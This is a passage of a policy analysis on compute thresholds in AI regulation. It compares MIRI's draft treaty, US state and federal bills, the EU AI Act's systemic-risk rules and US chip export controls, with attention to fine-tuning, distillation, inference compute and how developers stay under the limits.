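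Step C involves no training, so no limit applies. The Technical Body may test models from declared runs, and the drafters expect it to watch for new ways of getting more out of old models. If the student did alarmingly well with 100 times the usual inference compute, the results could justify lower limits for future runs. The body could not use its power to pause the student's training run, because that run would already be over. The drafters chose not to control how people use finished models because that would take much more intrusive monitoring, and they plan to stop training before a model exists that would need it.

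## American AI laws that put numbers on fine-tuning and distillation

MIRI's draft leaves distillation to its inspectors and has no rule for adding up successive rounds of fine-tuning. American lawmakers have tried to write rules for both into law. None of these laws bans training above a set amount of compute. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold mostly has to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would in a treaty. But the drafters still had to define what counts as training, and they have done so in several ways since 2023.

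### The 2023 order and California's vetoed bill

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold applied until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting, which it had 90 days to do. More than a year later it still hadn't, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They also found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had replaced the threshold.

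California's legislature tried to be more exact in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Smaller modifications would have produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies.

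A fixed number for fine-tuning is easier to apply than a percentage, because people who fine-tune another company's model often don't know how much compute went into it but do know how much they used themselves. Under SB 1047, they would still have needed to know whether the original exceeded 10^26 FLOP. However, a fixed number is a larger share of the original compute for some models than for others. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model, but only 6% for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model.

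The fine-tuning limit applied only if the starting model was already above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^25 operations, whose later fine-tuning apparently would not have counted at all.

The dollar amounts caused a different problem, because the price of compute changes. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 run at around $100 million. If prices halve, the same run costs $50 million and drops out of the bill, which then covers only runs above 2 × 10^26. The final bill had the Government Operations Agency update the compute thresholds from 2027. An earlier version gave this job to a new Frontier Model Division, which could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor in the statute, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought in hardly any new models, since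 a run of that size cost about $10 million. Drafters who include a power to adjust one threshold should check that another doesn't cancel its effect.

### The clause about performance

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether the state should regulate AI systems by their cost and number of computations or instead evaluate their actual risks. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 had gone some way toward the second approach by also covering any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

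This wording would have dealt with drift, because the bill would have covered smaller runs as methods improved, without any agency having to act. At the threefold yearly improvement used earlier, it would have covered a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, which matches a 10^26 FLOP run from 2024.

It would also have been much harder to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that, as far as the public knew, nobody had trained. Someone would have had to extrapolate its scores from smaller models. Benchmarks also go out of date, so a developer planning a run in 2028 might have needed to know how a hypothetical 2024 model would have done on a test written in 2027. The developer would have had to make this comparison before training, when it could only guess at the new model's scores too.

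The clause might not have covered distillation either. It tied expected performance to the "quantity of computing power" used in training, but a student model can perform well because of its teacher model, so a court could have read the clause either way.

A treaty commission would probably find such a test easier to use than a private developer would, because it could choose the benchmarks itself and publish a reference score each year. Negotiators would then have a limit that adjusts as capability changes, but the reference score would cause an argument every year.

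### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and has no cost test for models. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law therefore covers a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then given 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. This closes the gap in SB 1047 for models that start below the threshold.

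The law is less clear about companies that modify another company's model. Under the codified text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the model's compute total includes the original training run. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A firm that lightly fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations therefore seems to produce a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. That is sensible in a disclosure law, since otherwise many hobbyists would have to file reports. But a treaty that copied the definition would leave nobody responsible for the modified model.

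SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and recommend any changes each year, starting by January 2027. *Comments on the Draft Report*, which the legal research group LawAI wrote while California was preparing its policy, had recommended periodic reviews and an updater with enough information and expertise. It also recommended using compute as a first filter, with capability tests as a complement. California adopted the reviews, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

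In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and called its compute threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. If its co-founder's later statement about training compute counts operations the same way the statute does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not "frontier models" in California, even some that advanced the frontier. Within about a year, the threshold seems to have missed models at the frontier, though the legislature had expected the gap to appear behind it.

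New York briefly went further on distillation. As passed in June 2025, the state's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. A client alert on JD Supra gives the definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. Including "output" was a good choice because it covers smaller models trained on ordinary text that the larger model wrote, which a narrower technical definition would miss.

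The rest of the clause was weaker. Someone would have had to decide when a student's capabilities were "similar" to its teacher's, and a student could be far behind its teacher and still be dangerous. The $5 million floor was also high. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos give, that buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's limit for training any new model.

The distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law applies from January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment followed California's approach and removed both the distillation clause and the dollar cost of training. The New York State Senate's *An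 Act to amend the general business law* (2026) retains the 10^26 threshold and California's rule for counting later fine-tuning. From 2028, a new state office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the law.

New York could have repaired the clause by lowering the floor or defining "similar". Instead it adopted California's definition, which lets companies follow the same definition in both states but removed the only American provision that put a number on distillation. The teacher's compute no longer counts in either state, unless a court decides that training a new student is a "material modification" of its teacher, which would be a strained reading.

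### The federal bills of 2026

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, uses nearly the same definition. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with four other representatives, according to Obernolte's office. The bill tracker LegiScan shows that the House referred it to two committees. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

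The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or any other "substantial modification". The bill has no distillation clause. Its definition of "substantial modification" is also poorly suited to counting compute, because it refers to changes in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. The definition seems intended to determine when a developer must publish a new risk assessment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue criteria, and could presumably resolve the problem.

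The heavier duties depend on the size of the company.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess the framework |

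The FRONTIER Act's tests of company size don't solve the distillation problem, even though a company's budget stays the same however it trains its models, because the Act applies them on top of the compute line. A company that spent $20 billion and never trained a model above 10^26 would not be in any tier. The tests spare smaller companies some duties without bringing in any extra models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a related criticism of rules based on individual models, that the capabilities of an AI system increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it.

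Under the bill, the Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. This is odd, because the Under Secretary must set the threshold where it will include the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted.

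Legislators might want officials to be able to loosen a limit but not tighten it, because this assures companies that the law can't be extended to them without a vote and avoids burdening developers of models that turn out to be harmless. The effect would be worse in a treaty than in a disclosure law. If the parties could relax the limit by adjustment but needed a full amendment to tighten it, drift and deadlock would both favour whichever party wanted looser limits.

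The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a smaller bill, provides for covered models to be designated later, so its reach would depend on which models are designated.

The federal proposals differ most over who can stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes provisional orders of up to 45 days and final orders of up to 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

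Anthropic's draft bill reverses the sequence by requiring the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before it could block a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after the company had shared it with some congressional offices. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend the model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

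The numbers in that test don't make it a bright line, because a judge would have to predict the casualties of a future event, probably from evidence that experts disagree about. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures and has the same difficulty. But under the FRONTIER Act an order can stop the model first and the developer can challenge the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until the court rules, unless the judge grants an interim order.

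Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also objected that the judge must consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but has no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Anthropic's reason for caution appears in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the draft, which supports letting the government block dangerous deployments but warns against overly broad regulatory power. The company's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), described the draft as a translation of that framework that left out some of what the company would like to see in law. After the criticism,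 Anthropic called the wording that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The court requirement would protect developers from an official who abused the power to suspend models. Treaty drafters have the same worry about an international director. They could address much of it by making the director's orders expire after a short time, as the FRONTIER Act does, without requiring the director to win a court case first.

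### Correction factors for reused models

None of the current American texts adjusts for how efficiently a developer used the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose rules that would.

| Technique | Proposed rule | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | A scaling-law estimate that 14.4% more compute lowers prediction error by 2% |
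| Reusing a model as a teacher | Cover the student if the teacher is over the line, or lower the line up to tenfold | Savings of about 2.5-fold to 50-fold in different experiments |
| Enlarging a trained model | Lower the line from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | Compute savings of 20% to 76% |
| Extra inference compute | Convert it into equivalent training compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training |

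The 15% rule starts from a question about measurement: how much extra training produces an improvement that one can distinguish from chance? Pistillo and Villalobos use data from Chinchilla, a well-known 2022 study of scaling laws, in which loss varied by about 1% at random. A fall of 2% would therefore be a real improvement with roughly 95% confidence. In their version of the scaling law, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so the necessary increase in compute is

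0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up. The rule adds together separate rounds of fine-tuning, unlike MIRI's draft. It also exempts nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. They had good reason to want an exemption, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The calculation is weak because it treats fine-tuning as more pretraining. It shows when additional pretraining compute lowers prediction error, but developers fine-tune for other reasons. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves plot three families of models whose test scores rose considerably after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute, and they cite a method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1%. The reasoning training discussed in the first section probably took under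 a tenth of the compute of pretraining, so the rule would exempt the kind of post-training that has recently mattered most. SB 53 counts the operations used in such training but gives them no extra weight.

Drafters would also have to write out the formula. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that their rule would bring in models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. By simple addition, a developer of such a model would have to spend another 8.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning before the total reached the American line. They may have had some other calculation in mind, and two regulators could easily apply the sentence differently. (The EU has since chosen a cut-off of one third for a similar purpose.)

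The tenfold correction for reuse is a rough figure. Orca, a student of OpenAI's models, used about a tenth of the compute behind ChatGPT. MiniMA, a distilled version of a Llama model, used one-fiftieth of its teacher's compute. In another set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5-fold. Some of the other evidence measures parameters or training steps rather than compute. For reinforcement learning, one study found savings of 10- to 15-fold when a new model only had to match an old one, and 2- to 5-fold when it had to do better. "Up to tenfold" is a fair summary for a policy paper, but a treaty that applied a tenfold correction to every student model would overstate the compute of some and understate that of others.

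A rule that covers every student model whose teacher model is over the threshold needs no such estimate. It would resemble New York's abandoned clause without the $5 million floor. Regulators would have to know about teachers that developers never release, and the rule would cover tiny students as well as capable ones. In a disclosure law, that could mean a lot of paperwork about harmless models. In a treaty that bans training runs, drafters could use the teacher's size to decide which students need approval, without banning them all.

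Inference is the hardest to convert into an equivalent amount of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would ordinarily use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If a developer raised that a thousandfold, to 10^14, they would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. The evidence includes a coding model for which ten times as many attempts at a mathematics test helped as much as five times the training compute. In mathematics and coding, very large increases in inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Hundreds of models would then be candidates for regulation, which Pistillo and Villalobos concede would be difficult to enforce. They also expect cost to limit the practice, because the developer pays for the extra inference on every request. That cost matters for a product with millions of users, but much less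 for a government or a small group with one important problem to solve.

### The sample project under the American rules

In step A, the developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the fine-tuning takes 2.25% of the original compute. Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, the original training and the fine-tuning add up to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the 10^26 threshold. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning doesn't count, and it would take seven such runs to reach 15%.

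Step B, the student trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, is also outside all three texts. If the developer starts from the model in step A instead of from scratch, the total rises to about 4.9 × 10^24, which is still outside them. New York's original clause would probably have missed the student as well, because its training would cost around $800,000. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies for this gap, which lead to opposite results here. With a tenfold correction, the student counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is eight times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training but less than a tenth of the American threshold. If the law instead covered every student of a teacher trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would include this one, whose teacher used 5 × 10^26.

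In step C the developer runs the student with 100 times the usual inference compute, which no American text counts. By the study's conversion, this could be worth up to 100 times the training compute, making the student equivalent to a model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American line. If the correction for distillation also applies, the figure is 8 × 10^26, well above the line. At the lower rate from the mathematics test, the two figures are about 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the student again crosses the line only if a regulator multiplies the corrections. Nobody measured the savings in combination, and they may overlap. A regulator who multiplied them would also have to accept that someone could move the student in and out of the frontier category by changing a setting.

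## The EU AI Act: a presumption that the Commission can change or override

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold, but officials can override it in either direction. Under the American laws, a model below the threshold stays outside the rules however capable it is. The EU Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on providers of those with "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is much milder than a treaty ban because nobody needs permission to train such a model, but it is the closest working example of a numerical limit administered by a standing body.

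### The presumption and two ways around it

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also decide to put a model in the class regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

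A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before pretraining starts, since they plan large runs well in advance.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, though it can use forecast test scores if the model doesn't exist yet. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so a provider can't delay them with a weak one. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts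 change substantially.

Because models are compared with the most advanced ones, the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise as AI improves. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 may therefore have a good case for an exemption in 2026, even though its capabilities haven't changed. This makes sense in a law meant to concentrate on the leading developers, but it would be a serious flaw in a treaty, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when somebody builds a stronger one. Treaty drafters who borrow the rebuttal procedure should probably tie it to a fixed level of capability.

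The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider. The criteria include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, test results and autonomy. They also include its reach in the EU market, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access. The annex gives no weights or minimum scores, so the Commission has to use its judgement.

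A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then investigate, though it can also designate a model without an alert. An alert doesn't oblige it to designate the model, so the panel's main power is to put a reasoned warning on record that officials would find awkward to ignore.

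| Question | Who decides | Check on the decision | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a model above 10^25 FLOP exempt? | Commission | Provider can go to court | The extra duties apply |
| Should a model below the line be included? | Commission | Provider can go to court, or ask for a reassessment after six months | The model stays outside |
| Should the line move? | Commission | Parliament or Council can object | The old number stands |

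### Moving the line

The Commission changes the threshold by delegated act, a measure that lets it amend limited parts of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97, it consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. Either body can reject the new threshold, but not amend it, within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Rejection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

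No single government has a veto, and nobody has to ratify anything. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate used earlier, they would improve by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.7 during the objection period and 9 during a two-year ratification.

An objection would also do less damage than a veto under MIRI's draft. If Parliament blocked a lower threshold, the Commission could still designate models one at a time, and if the Council blocked a higher one, the Commission could accept more rebuttals. Both would take far more staff time than changing the threshold.

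The Commission has not yet used these powers. The Act's preamble calls 10^25 an "initial" threshold that should change with technology (the passage is also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). EU legislators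 left 10^25 in place when they amended the Act in July 2026, and there is no sign of a change since.

The Commission never adopted a new number, so the objection period can't explain this delay. Article 51 requires it to act "when necessary" but sets no date. In California, by contrast, a department conducts a yearly review but can't change anything. A treaty could combine the two by requiring the body that can move the limit to decide by a fixed date each year whether to do so.

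### Which computation counts

The Commission's guidelines fill in what the Act leaves open. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25? |
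|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training of the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
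| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That is practical, but it lets a developer lower its count by publishing a dataset. Most would not want to share their data with competitors, though a firm slightly above the threshold might think it worthwhile. The guidelines don't specify when the data has to become public.

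Four outside experts had suggested a narrower rule in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). They would not count the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data, because other developers could train on the same data, as they could on a book. They would count that compute only if the data depends on the state of the model in training, or if a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next word. They point out that one well-known dataset came from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. However, the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count, so the Commission had little room to adopt this rule.

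Providers may be off by 30% in their estimates. A provider could therefore honestly report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that reached the threshold.

### The one-third rule

If the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the model's total. If another company does the training, that company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for counting fine-tuning.

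The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third cut-off and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". An outside company could probably add reasoning training on the scale of o1's without coming near the cut-off.

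But the cut-off is only indicative. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could hold a company responsible for one that does, even if it falls below the cut-off. The company might fairly complain that it had relied on the cut-off.

The guidelines also do not explain whether successive modifications are counted together. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% as much compute as went into the version it received. The total compute more than doubles, but no company crosses the cut-off.

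A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback cut-off. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the fallback is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fallback can be much stricter than the usual cut-off, which for a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be about 1.7 × 10^26, fifty times higher. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask the original provider for the training compute, but the provider has no matching reason to disclose it.

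The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the smaller number. This threshold also leaves room for judgement, since a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation and published the final guidelines less than three months after the consultation began. It could act quickly because the number is in guidance that nobody else has to approve. Treaty drafters could similarly put the main limit in the treaty text and secondary definitions in a document that the standing body can revise alone.

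### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

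It is unclear how many models are above the threshold. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand count of more than 30 in May 2026, but the same site had reported 12 "notable" models in April. The two counts may cover different sets of models. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues don't narrow the number much, since their intervals for three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. If the count of more than 30 is about right, the unit has roughly one employee per model.

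There seems to be no public record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting a rebuttal. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually appear there. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to conclude that the Commission won't use its discretion.

### The advice to raise the threshold

The Joint Research Centre study advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Erben and colleagues thought a threshold of 10^25 would include too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission published the study without adopting its conclusions.

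The study considered tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but developers would find it harder to plan, and a leading company could shift it by choosing what to disclose. The study therefore leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. When smaller models catch up with the old frontier, the study generally favours leaving the threshold alone and relying on designation, since lowering it would bring in many obsolete models.

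This is a sensible division of labour if the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. The study assumes that training compute, which had been growing four- to fivefold a year, will keep outpacing gains in efficiency. It warns that faster efficiency gains could undermine the approach. That may have happened in 2026, since California's threshold of 10^26 already seems to miss some frontier models. The Commission may have avoided a mistake by being slow to raise its own threshold, because at 10^26 it would have had to designate leading models routinely, using a procedure meant for exceptions.

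### Gaming the number and lobbying the officials

A published threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Erben and colleagues accept that thresholds push developers towards methods that use less compute, and that every definition rewards designs that comply only technically. For example, if regulators count only the largest of several combined models, a developer can hide compute in the others.

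Regulators can check a reported figure by estimating it twice, once from the chips used and once from the model's size and training data. But the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when made in good faith, so a developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 might not stand out. Cloud providers' records would be better evidence, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

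Defenders of the threshold reply that cutting compute usually means accepting a weaker model, and that the Commission can still designate any dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The second reply is stronger, and no American law in force contains a similar power. But the power will deter only developers who expect the Commission to use it, and putting off work on the criteria did not help create that expectation.

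Designation invites lobbying. A company whose model is under review has a lot to gain from persuading a few officials, and its competitors have a reason to argue the other way. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could also time their disclosures to influence assessments. The Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, and providers can challenge its decisions in court, so there are some safeguards.

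Writing a numerical threshold into the law doesn't prevent political pressure if somebody has the power to change it. The clearest case of such pressure so far, from France and Germany, was about the threshold. Raising it would relieve several companies at once, so a government can ask for that openly without appearing to favour one of them.

### The sample project under the AI Act

In step A, the developer would need about fifteen times as much fine-tuning to reach the cut-off of one third of the open model's training compute. If it could neither find nor estimate that compute, the cut-off would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and its 9 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning would make it a provider. This should be rare, because it could estimate the compute of most open models from the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

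In step B, the developer trains a student with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If it trains the student from scratch, it is the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. Whether the student also falls into the systemic-risk class depends on how much of the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs counts toward the student's total. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher don't count. If the outputs are public, the compute used to generate them doesn't count either, and the total stays at 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

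If the outputs are private, the total could be much higher. By the study's rules of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), while generating a token takes about two per parameter. Suppose the teacher writes all of the student's training text, the student reads it once, and the teacher has *r* times as many active parameters. The total is then

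8 × 10^23 × (1 + *r*/3) FLOP,

which passes 10^25 when *r* is about 35. If the developer generates ten samples for each one it keeps, a teacher only 3.5 times as large is enough. But if generating the data takes a quarter as much compute as training on it, as with phi-4, the total is only 10^24.

If the developer starts from the step A model, the original model's compute now counts toward 10^25, so the total is 4.9 × 10^24 before adding any private outputs. But the one-third test for an ordinary model counts only operations that directly update parameters. By that measure the developer has used about 22% of the original compute, too little to make it a provider. The student could therefore cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone clearly having to notify the Commission. The Commission could probably close this gap by finding that the developer had significantly changed the model's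 capabilities.

Step C adds nothing to the total because it involves no training. The Commission could still designate the student if the extra inference compute made it capable enough, since Annex XIII covers test results and autonomy. Under MIRI's draft, the same results could justify only tighter limits on future training runs.

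## US chip export controls: products built under the line and licences granted by judgement

Most of the AI rules described so far are too new to have much of a record, but American export controls on AI chips date from 2022 and have run into both problems that worry treaty drafters. Nvidia twice designed chips to fall just outside the numerical limits. Officials then relied more on case-by-case licences, and their decisions came to involve trade negotiations and payments to the government. The comparison with a treaty is limited because the controls cover hardware rather than training runs, and a single government writes them.

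### The 2022 limits and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the first controls in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. It required a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions.

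The first condition was a processing performance score, with a limit of 4,800. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second condition was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results.

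Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The bureau seems to have drawn the line to cover that chip. Exporters could still sell chips that crossed the line if they got a licence, but the bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

A month later Nvidia announced the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way. The resulting H800 kept the H100's score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links, which hurt its customers less than slower arithmetic would have.

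The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how little the H800's slower links mattered. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using custom software to make up for the links, and then built R1 on top of V3. R1's training compute is about four times MIRI's proposed cap. California's vetoed bill and New York's original act likewise covered only models that exceeded both a compute limit and a cost limit. Developers can avoid any test that joins two conditions with "and" by staying under either limit.

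### Performance density and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule on 17 October 2023, a year and ten days after announcing the first one. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test, kept the limit of 4,800, and added a second limit, on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that exceeded either limit needed a licence. The bureau said the density limit would "preempt future workarounds". Export Compliance Daily reported most of the numbers and the bureau's reason for the change, which was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

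| Processing score | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed |
| From 2,400 to just under 4,800 | From 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Exporter may be able to ship after notifying the government |
| 1,600 or more (but under 4,800) | From 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exporter may be able to ship after notifying the government |

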